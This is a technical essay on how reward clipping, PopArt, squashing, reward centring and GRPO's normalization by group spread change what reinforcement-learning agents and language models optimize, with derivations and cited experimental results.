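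These cases are better evidence for the flattening than for the reference point, because ghosts, pellets and pins are all gains. The reference point follows from the formula, but van Hasselt and colleagues did not test it by adding a constant to the scores and checking whether their agents began to gamble.

### PopArt: rescaling without changing the objective

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted the benefits of clipping without its side effects. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets. The network learns to predict $n$, the number of standard deviations a move's value lies above or below the average, and the agent recovers the value estimate as $\mu + \sigma n$.

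If the software changed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and did nothing else, every estimate would change with them. So whenever they move to new values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, it also adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant term $b$ of the network's last layer:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

For example, if the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, the network represents a move worth 150 as 1. If the average rises to 200 and the standard deviation to 100, the same move becomes −0.5, which still stands for 150. The same linear conversion applies to every move, so the best move stays the best, whether or not it is risky. Clipping is nonlinear and applies to each reward before averaging, so it can change which gamble has the higher average.

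PopArt also made the size of updates more consistent across 57 Atari games than clipping did. The typical size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw scores, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt. Final performance with PopArt was at least as good as with clipping in 32 of the games. The median difference was 0.4 percentage points of normalized score, but the mean difference was 34 because scores changed greatly in a few games.

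Two later studies disagreed on whether clipping was still worthwhile. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games at once. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score without PopArt was 59.7% with clipping and 0.3% without it. With PopArt, it was 110.7% with clipping and 107.0% without. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate agent on each game and found that clipping did better than PopArt overall, although PopArt did clearly better in several games, including Centipede. They suggested that counting rewards instead of adding them up is a good strategy in many of the games. They also mentioned that changing the rewards might affect how readily an agent takes risks, but left the question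 to future research.

An agent may fail to learn an objective even when its training method preserves that objective. Dann and Thangarajah built a game that begins as Pong and switches, after ten points, to another game whose rewards are about 1,000 times larger. The agent with PopArt made no real progress beyond the Pong phase. They argued that the first large rewards probably inflated $\sigma$ so much that Pong's small rewards had almost no effect on the updates. Schaul and colleagues saw performance collapse repeatedly in Asterix, where PopArt's scale jumped when the score reset.

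### Squashing, and whether any of this still matters

Many Atari agents after DQN used a gentler alternative to clipping. It passes the targets through the function

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + \epsilon x$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In 2021 Dann and Thangarajah called this the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards in Atari, and the leading agent of the time, Agent57, used it. The square root never becomes completely flat, so a strike is worth more than a single pin.

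In a game without chance, squashing a total does not change which total is largest. When outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the squashed targets, and the squashing function has the same general shape as prospect theory's value function, with zero as the reference point. Take a one-off choice between a sure −3.5 and an even chance of −8 or 0, and ignore the small $\epsilon$ term. The sure loss is squashed to −1.12 and the gamble averages −1 after squashing, so the agent gambles, even though this is half a point worse on average. If every outcome is 8 points higher, the sure 4.5 is squashed to 1.35 and the gamble averages 1, so the agent takes the sure 4.5. Squashing therefore fails the shift test too, though it takes larger rewards to produce the effect.

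Clipping is still used. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) discusses it as one of the design choices behind the Atari experiments, and warns that it makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 identical to the agent, even if they come from very different situations. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the popular software library stable-baselines3 divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread and also clips them. Clipping scaled rewards affects only those that are unusually large for the task, so a policy would be reference-dependent only where such rewards are possible.

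For a language model, the effect of clipping would depend on the grader. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, limits of −1 and 1 change nothing. A reward model's scores can lie well outside those limits, and the zero of its scale is usually arbitrary. Clipping such scores at fixed levels would therefore put the reference point in an arbitrary place, and two reward models that agreed on every comparison could train policies with different attitudes to risk. (PPO and GRPO have a well-known clipping step of their own, but it limits how far an update can push the policy's probabilities and leaves the rewards alone.)

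### Adding a constant at every step

In many tasks the agent collects a reward at each step until the episode ends. Adding a constant $c$ to each reward adds $c$ times the number of steps to the total. Suppose one route earns a total of 3 in 2 steps and another earns 4 in 10 steps. The totals become $3 + 2c$ and $4 + 10c$, so the long route is better when $c$ is above −0.125. At $c = -0.2$ the totals are 2.6 and 2, and the policy switches to the short route.

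A baseline of −0.2 or any other number would not have this effect. The cancellation proof requires the subtracted number to be independent of the policy's actions, but here the total changes by $2c$ or $10c$ depending on the route. Subtracting the group mean afterwards doesn't restore the original gap between the two totals.

The two totals moved by different amounts, so the switch is not a failed shift test, though it looks like one. If the trainer adds 5 to the total of every episode, whatever its length, the policy's choice stays the same. The constant that caused the switch also doesn't give the policy a risk attitude, because the policy still maximizes an average, though of a different quantity.

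Zero still has a special role when episodes can end, because ending stops the rewards, which is equivalent to receiving zero at every later step. Ending therefore lowers the agent's total reward if the later rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applies this reasoning to a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent avoids actions that lead to certain death when rewards are between 0 and 1, but seeks them out when rewards are between −1 and 0, because death is still worth 0, which is then the best available outcome.

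### Agents that would not finish, and agents that finished too soon

The same thing has happened in practice in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. Two common formulas for the agent's reward both increase with $D$, but $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, while $\log D$ is never positive.

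*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a reward for imitation favours an agent that does not imitate the expert. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, the first step earns about 0.3 and the second about 0.48. An agent that returns from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing for that step, but it can then earn the 0.3 again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 0.77 for copying the expert and 1.06 for going back once before reaching the goal.

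*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows when an agent earns more by looping forever than by finishing. Suppose each expert action earns $R$ and every other action earns 0. At the last step, the agent can finish and collect $R$, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions indefinitely. Alternating earns 0 now, $R$ on the next step, and $R$ on every second step after that, which is worth $R\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This exceeds $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.618, and researchers normally use values close to 1.

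Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the sign of the reward alone can strongly affect an agent's performance. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad position, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every action. The reward was therefore the same positive constant at every step. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because staying up longer earned more reward. The same positive reward formula failed completely on tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

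Negative rewards work well when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Jena and colleagues also tested small grid worlds with other exits. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. In these worlds, agents trained with the negative formula settled on worse policies, which they explain by noting that any quick exit stops the penalties. An agent that walks into lava here is taking the quickest exit, though its behavior could look like a desperate gamble.

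Researchers have proposed two remedies. Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for what comes after the episode ends, so that it no longer defaults to zero. Jena and colleagues found that this remedy did not distinguish well between good and bad endings, and instead used $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. They proved that, assuming a perfect discriminator, an agent would then neither loop nor quit early. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticized an earlier method that used essentially the same formula, because early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the clumsy agent, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. The proof does not resolve this objection, because it compares fixed total rewards and does not follow the learning process. The formula did work better, however, in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds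 with several exits.

### When the task never ends

In a continuing task, such as managing a queue of jobs that never runs out, the agent can't end the episode, so it receives the constant equally often under every policy. Adding $c$ to each reward therefore raises every policy's average reward per step by $c$ and doesn't change how the policies rank.

The constant can still slow learning. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state, which is 100 times $c$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states whose values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent chooses actions using the differences between these values, which are at most about 2, but the network first has to learn the offset of about 100 that they share. Reward centring removes this offset by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.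 The three values then become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

They tested this on a queueing problem in which the agent considers how many servers are free when deciding whether to accept a job worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. They made five versions of the problem by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all the rewards. The learning curves differed substantially between versions without centring but were almost the same with it. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later reported that centring improved results on average, both on simulated robots and on Atari games.

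Of the methods discussed so far, reward centring is the most like a person getting used to a salary. The comparison level follows recent experience, and a reward counts as good or bad only relative to that level. In a continuing task, however, centring does not change which policy is best.

The guarantee does not hold when episodes can end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every step worth 0, and wandering around forever is then as good as going straight to the goal.

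A language model's response is an episode that ends, and the model largely controls its length. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a penalty of 0.001 per token makes a correct 1,000-token answer worth no more than an immediate wrong guess.

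## Dividing by the group's spread when answers are right or wrong

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can change which policy training settles on, unlike subtracting their mean. The effect is easiest to work out when a checker gives each response a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, as is usual in training on mathematics.

### What GRPO maximizes

Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. The rewards for that prompt have a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the sample mean and standard deviation are close to these values, so the average update is

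$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The $p$ in the numerator drops out by the cancellation proof. What remains is the gradient of the average reward, which is $p$ itself when rewards are 0 and 1. Without the division, training would simply climb $p$. With it, training climbs whatever function of $p$ has the slope $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and that function is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$:

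$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reached the same formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and noted that the curve is a variance-stabilizing transformation, a standard tool in statistics. When someone estimates a success rate from a fixed number of trials, the sampling error is largest if the true rate is near one half, but on the arcsine scale the error is about the same at every rate.

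The scores of individual responses can look like loss aversion when the policy usually succeeds, because the rarer outcome gets the larger score. On a prompt with $p = 0.9$, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.33 and a wrong one gets −3, so a failure counts nine times as much as a success. The policy also succeeds nine times as often as it fails, so the scores average zero. The ratio is the same before the division, when the scores are 0.1 and −0.9, and it reverses on a prompt with $p = 0.1$.

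For a single prompt, the division doesn't change the best policy, because $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ increases with $p$ and so the same policy maximizes both. Attitude to risk also makes no difference within a prompt when rewards are right-or-wrong. Every attempt earns either 1 or 0, so a cautious agent and a reckless one would both choose the method most likely to earn 1. Relabelling the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 doesn't change the updates, so there is no reference dependence either.

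### When prompts compete

One network answers every prompt, so an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another. GRPO does gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over all prompts, where $p$ is the policy's probability of solving a prompt. It therefore weights a small gain in $p$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 3.3 at 0.1 and about 10 at 0.01. A prompt the policy solves 99% of the time gets the same weight as one it solves 1% of the time.

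Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.192 to the objective, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.100. The same five-point gain adds about 1.9 times as much on the easier prompt. GRPO's objective improves if one prompt goes from 0.90 to 0.95 while another falls from 0.55 to 0.47, even though the average success rate drops from 72.5% to 71%.

The curve is concave below one half and convex above it, so for the same average success rate, GRPO's objective is higher when success is spread evenly across hard prompts or unevenly across easy ones. Suppose the policy could settle on either of two styles of working. One solves every prompt 30% of the time, and the other solves half of the prompts 10% of the time and the rest 50% of the time. Both average 30%, but the even style scores 1.16 on the objective and the uneven style 1.11. If one style instead solves every prompt 70% of the time, and the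 other solves half of the prompts 50% of the time and the rest 90%, the uneven style scores higher, at 2.03 to 1.98.

The curve describes an attitude to how success is distributed over prompts, not to uncertain outcomes within one prompt. It therefore differs from the concave and convex curves economists use to describe attitudes to risk. A user who sends one of these prompts at random has the same chance of a correct answer under either style. The curve's shape is also the reverse of prospect theory's value function, which is convex below the reference point and concave above it. The turning point at one half is a chance of success, so it doesn't move if the trainer adds a constant to every reward.

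Other ways of weighting responses lead to other curves. Davis and Recht show that fine-tuning on the average of a prompt's correct answers is approximately gradient ascent on $\log p$, whose weight of $1/p$ is large only for hard prompts. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately gives the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. They see no reason to prefer any of these curves to plain $p$. If a model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, all the curves have the same optimum, though training may reach it by different paths. They compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

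Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove the arcsine result again and point out that the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ multiplies the reward but not the penalty for drifting from the reference model, if the trainer adds that penalty after dividing. The penalty is therefore weaker relative to the reward on very hard and very easy prompts. If the trainer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, the penalty changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the arcsine curve.

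### Small groups flatten the curve

All of this assumes large groups. Davis and Recht also derive the exact curve for a group of any size. Its slope at $p$ is the score a response would get if correct minus the score it would get if wrong, averaged over how many of the other responses in the group are correct. With small groups the curve is flatter at the ends than the arcsine, and the small constant that programmers add to the divisor brings it even closer to a straight line.

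The table gives the weights that follow from the exact formula, with that constant left out.

| Chance of a correct answer | Very large group | Group of 64 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

In a group of eight, a lone correct answer scores 2.65 however unlikely it was, and the weight can't go above that. So the extra weight on very hard prompts is fivefold in theory but only about 1.4-fold at this common group size. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses to get 95% of the update it would get in a very large group, and a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69.

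### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the weighting a "question-level difficulty bias", because questions that are too easy or too hard count for more than the rest. It proposes a corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's spread. GRPO also divides by the length of each response, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

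The accompanying experiment trained the model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers became substantially shorter and accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but weak evidence about the difficulty weighting, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once and the main effect was on length.

The weighting is a bias if the trainer wants the highest average accuracy on the training prompts. But that average depends on which prompts someone chose, often by collecting whatever problems had checkable answers. Including twice as many hard problems would also have changed their total weight. There is no special reason to prefer the plain average unless the mix of prompts reflects how people will use the model.

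Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size. In gradient methods, the safe size of a step depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. Curvature is therefore low when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a large step is safe there, while a prompt with $p$ near one half may need a smaller step. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ makes steps larger for prompts near 0 or 1 relative to those near one half.

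They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, groups of eight and three runs per method. The methods all subtracted the group mean and differed only in what they divided by. The table gives the final accuracy on GSM8K, split by problem difficulty, and on MATH, a harder set.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
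| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Dividing by the group's own standard deviation gave better results in every case, by one to four points. The methods performed equally well for the first 100 of 500 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO led the method without division by about 7 points on the hard problems, but the gap then narrowed. Ge and colleagues used the learning rate that best suited the method without division, so the comparison did not favour GRPO.

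The advantage disappeared in a run with a model of 7 billion parameters that could already solve 68% of its training prompts. Accuracy on those prompts ended at 85.9% with division by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch's and 86.1% with neither. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Ge and colleagues explain that in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ estimated from the group lies between 2 and 3. One prompt can therefore get at most 1.5 times the weight of another, and the few prompts still producing mixed groups in this run were already similar. On a harder training set, GRPO's division again did best on a held-out test, by about 6 points over no division, but this was a single run on a small benchmark.

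The two descriptions of the division are compatible. In their main proof, Ge and colleagues assume that updates for different prompts don't interfere with each other, in which case the weights only determine how fast each prompt improves. If the updates do interfere, a larger step for one prompt also gives it more influence over the shared parameters, and the weights become part of the objective. On GSM8K, they found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training but increasingly overlapped later, so the step-size description fits early training better than late training.

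They also propose a variant that keeps the adaptive step without the weighting. It picks prompts with a probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by that same standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so the average update again points towards higher average accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter run, this variant finished at 87.1%, one point above the run without division. The lead is small, but it suggests that training can gain the benefit Ge and colleagues describe without adopting the arcsine objective.

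Their defence has limits when the reward depends on more than whether the answer is right. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that in long tasks with rare success, dividing by the group's spread can magnify a tiny extra reward until it dominates training.

### Groups in which every answer agrees

Bay and Yearick put the rival methods on one scale. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

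$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The update points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and its size is proportional to $\sigma$ in GRPO and to $\sigma^2$ in Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four. The update with one correct answer is therefore 66% as large as the update with four in GRPO, and 44% as large in Dr. GRPO. GRPO still pushes harder on prompts of medium difficulty, but it gives very easy and very hard prompts more relative weight than Dr. GRPO, which pushes on each prompt in proportion to what the step adds to average accuracy.

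Unanimous groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, have a $\sigma$ of zero and contribute nothing under either method. The chance of getting one is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick estimated how often this happens using Big-Math, which gives Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems. They found that 44% of groups would be unanimous with eight answers per group, and 17% still would be with 64, partly because the model solved 11% of the problems either every time or never.

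In the same data, dividing by the spread gives problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% a larger share of the total update. With very large groups, their share would be 24.7% with GRPO, which divides by the spread, and 13.9% with Dr. GRPO, which does not. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, starting from the Big-Math success rates, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

That simulation trained on 6,000 prompts for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Each prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one could not hurt another. The result therefore compares how fast the two methods learn, not how they handle trade-offs between prompts. Dividing by the group's spread, which is never above 0.5, also at least doubles every update. Unless the learning rates compensated for this, part of GRPO's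 lead came from taking bigger steps.

DAPO, another popular relative of GRPO, discards unanimous groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes it as drawing more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This doesn't change the objective. The discarded groups would have contributed zero to the gradient, so leaving them out makes the average gradient larger without changing its direction.

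If the trainer instead redraws answers to the *same* prompt until a group contains both right and wrong ones, a very hard prompt gets a full update however many attempts it takes. With groups of eight, the weight at $p = 0.01$ would be about 34 instead of 2.6. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the version that redrew unanimous groups improved the hardest prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

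### Are advantages too low on hard prompts?

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that hard prompts get too little weight, whereas the Dr. GRPO paper argues that they get too much. Yang, Chen and colleagues compare each advantage, before any division, with the exact advantage, which subtracts the true success rate $p$ instead of the group's average. The error averages zero over all groups, but in mixed groups alone, the advantages are too low on average when $p$ is below one half and too high when it is above.

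This bias comes from selecting only mixed groups. With $p = 0.05$ and groups of eight, a mixed group contains at least one correct answer, so its average is at least 0.125. The mean over all mixed groups is about 0.15, three times the true rate, so the baseline for every response in such a group is too high. For groups of two to eight and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues prove that a prompt's advantages are too low more than 63% of the time if $p$ is below one half, more than 78% of the time if it is below one quarter, and always if it is below one eighth. The same bounds apply in reverse to easy prompts, whose advantages are too high.

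They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. At $p = 0.05$, a correct answer should get a normalized advantage of 4.4, but in a group of eight it can't get more than 2.65. The same limit flattens the arcsine curve in small groups.

Yang and colleagues warn that the error can make a policy learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. Without dividing by the group's spread, that doesn't follow from the selection effect alone. In the example above, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95, because including a response in its own baseline shrinks its average advantage to seven eighths of the exact value. A wrong answer gets about −0.145 instead of −0.05 in a mixed group but zero in a unanimous one, and the average over both kinds of group is −0.044, again seven eighths of the exact value. The average update therefore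 has the right direction and is scaled by the same factor on every prompt.

Their remedy tracks the model's recent accuracy and uses it to give more weight to responses to hard prompts and less to responses to easy ones. Adding it to GRPO and several variants improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Given the calculation above, this improvement is stronger evidence that extra weight on hard prompts helps than it is that the original advantages were wrong. Some methods add such weight on purpose, as a form of risk-seeking.

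### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

A trainer can also keep the group mean as the baseline but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains responses to many prompts. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, so the prompts' relative weights are the same as with no division. Training follows the gradient of the average of $p$, and only the step size varies from batch to batch.

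Batch-wide normalization is older than GRPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a common trick in PPO code to keep updates from becoming too large or too small. Many PPO programs compute the standard deviation over a small part of the batch, which can give a noisy result, according to the textbook.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, built a method for language models around batch-wide normalization. Their version for reasoning tasks subtracts the group mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A simpler version samples one response per prompt and subtracts the batch mean instead. In the simpler version, a wrong answer to a very hard prompt gets a negative score even though the policy almost never solves that prompt, because the model did better on other prompts. But the batch mean hardly depends on any one response, so it acts as an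 ordinary baseline and cancels out of the average update.

Hu and colleagues object to GRPO's division partly because a group with very similar rewards has a standard deviation near zero, which makes the advantages extremely large. This can't happen when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, and groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing. The objection is stronger for graded rewards.

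They also argue that GRPO overfits, and they tested this by training on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but 0% on the following year's competition, while their method reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per new problem, GRPO scored 0.4% and their method scored 40%. However, nobody would normally train on so few problems. With a full training set, the gap was small and didn't always favor their method. It scored 21.0% against GRPO's 19.0% on one competition, but 72% against 73% on a test set similar to the training problems. When the model used Python to solve mathematical problems, their method averaged 24.1% against 22.6%. This version also handled the drift penalty differently, so the normalization may not explain all of the improvement.

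Dividing by the batch's spread can also make training unstable. *Part I* (2025), which compared training tricks on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, found this on easy problems, where the policy soon got nearly everything right, so the batch's standard deviation shrank and the updates grew. Removing the division fixed the problem there but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. *Part I* also found that, with the group mean subtracted, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's, which is the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found on GSM8K.

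In larger comparisons, the choice hardly mattered. *The Art of Scaling* tested dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the batch's spread and not dividing at all on an 8-billion-parameter model, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The three performed similarly, and the researchers picked the batch version as marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, compared the same options, except that it computed the batch's spread over only part of a batch. It found no significant difference in accuracy or in how response length grew. In a much smaller test, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs and standard GRPO reached 52.6%, so Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its own two runs.

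These comparisons mostly measured average accuracy, but the arcsine objective should change how success is distributed across prompts. Two policies with the same average accuracy can solve quite different problems.

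## Dividing by the group's spread when rewards vary in size

When every answer is either right or wrong, dividing by the group's spread changes how much weight each prompt gets, but within a prompt the average update still points towards the better answers. This is no longer guaranteed when rewards vary in size. A trading agent's profit or a reward model's score can lie far from the rest of its group, and the division shrinks such rewards the most, so the policy can settle on an option with a much lower average reward.

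### An extreme reward raises its own divisor

If the worst response in the earlier group of eight (rewards of 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9) earns −100 instead of 2, the mean falls from 5 to −7.75 and the standard deviation rises from 2 to 34.9. That response's advantage is then −2.643. If it had earned −1,000,000, its advantage would have been −2.646.

The reason is that the outlier moves the mean and the standard deviation along with it. Suppose one reward lies a distance $\Delta$ from all the others, which are equal. The mean moves by $\Delta/G$, which leaves the outlier $\Delta(G-1)/G$ away from it, and the standard deviation is $|\Delta|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing the first by the second gives

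$$\frac{\Delta\,(G-1)/G}{|\Delta|\,\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of $\Delta$ cancels. No response in a group of $G$ can have an advantage above $\sqrt{G-1}$. The advantages in a group add up to zero and their squares add up to $G$. If one response has advantage $A$, the other advantages add up to $-A$, so their squares add up to at least $A^2/(G-1)$. So $A^2 + A^2/(G-1)$ can't exceed $G$, which means $A^2$ can't exceed $G-1$. The limit is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.94 for a group of 64.

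Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. They also show that as the outlier grows, every other response's advantage approaches $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, with the opposite sign to the outlier's, so the differences among the others vanish. In the example, the −100 shrinks the gap in advantage between the 9 and the 4s from 2.5 to less than 0.14. It also raises the advantage of the 4s from −0.5 to +0.34, so the trainer now encourages mediocre responses almost as much as the best one.

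The $G$ in this limit is the number of scores the software pools, which can be larger than the number of attempts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes an agent trained with four attempts per task. With four scores the limit would be 1.73, but some advantages reached sizes of 5 to 9 because the software computed the spread over the individual steps of all four attempts. There were up to 200 steps, and the limit for 200 scores is 14.1.

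### With two responses, only the winner matters

In a group of two, both rewards are equally far from the mean, and that distance is also the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by a million. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with groups of two, GRPO values a response by its chance of beating another response from the same policy, minus its chance of losing. The result also covers responses whose rewards are random.

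Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, use groups of two to show that the direction of the update can be wrong. Their example has three actions with fixed rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a policy that picks each one third of the time. The true gradient of the average reward, written as one number per action, and the average GRPO update are

$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-4,\,-1,\,5) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{9}(-2,\,0,\,2)$$

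The middle action earns 1, which is less than the average of 4/3, so the true gradient makes it less likely. GRPO leaves its probability unchanged, because the action earns more than one of the other two and less than the other. The two updates point in different directions, so changing the step size can't make them match.

The mistake does little harm in this example because the best action wins every comparison, so the policy still ends up choosing it. It can do more harm when rewards are random, because the option that wins most often may not have the highest average reward.

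The disaster option beats the safe option nine times out of ten. In a group that contains one of each, the disaster option scores +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, for an average of +0.8. Groups with two samples of the same option don't push the policy towards either option. So a policy choosing between these two moves towards the disaster option from any starting point, until it takes that option every time and gets an average reward of −8.2. The safe option beats the jackpot option just as often, so a policy choosing between those two stops taking the jackpot option, which has an average reward of 10.

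### How large the group has to be

Larger groups can correct this, but slowly. The following calculation assumes that each response's outcome is drawn independently (the result is different if one chance event affects the whole group). The policy again chooses between the safe and disaster options. Training moves it towards the disaster option whenever the advantages of the disaster samples in a group add up to more than zero on average.

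Suppose the policy nearly always takes the safe option, so that a group of eight contains seven rewards of 1 and one sample of the disaster option, which pays 2 with 90% probability and −100 with 10% probability. Because only that sample differs from the rest, its normalized score is +2.65 when it pays 2 and −2.65 when it pays −100. Its average score is therefore +2.1, and the policy learns to take the disaster option more often. If the group mean were subtracted without dividing by the spread, the average score would be −8.05.

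Now suppose the policy nearly always takes the disaster option, so that a group contains one safe sample and seven disaster samples. In 48% of such groups, none of the seven gets −100, and the safe sample scores −2.65 because it gets 1 while the others get 2. In the rest, the safe sample is above the mean, but the −100 makes the divisor so large that it scores only +0.35 if there is one disaster and +0.56 if there are two. The safe sample's average score across all these groups is −1.04. If the disaster were a loss of a million instead of 100, the average would only change to −1.03.

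The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes.

| Group size | Average score of a lone disaster sample | Average score of a lone safe sample | Share of disaster option in the settled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 100% |
| 8 | +2.1 | −1.0 | 100% |
| 16 | +3.1 | −0.5 | 100% |
| 32 | +4.5 | +0.07 | about 52% |
| 64 | +6.3 | +0.28 | about 23% |
| 1,000 | +25.3 | +0.30 | about 1.4% |

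The lone safe sample's average score turns positive at a group size of 29, and from that size up, a policy that always takes the disaster option starts to take it less often. At sizes of 26 to 28, the policy can also settle on a mixture, unless it already takes the disaster option almost every time. But the lone disaster sample's average score is positive at every group size, so no finite group removes the disaster option. With 64 responses per prompt, as in the original GRPO experiments, the policy settles on taking it about 23% of the time, for an average reward of about −1.1, compared with 1 for always playing safe.

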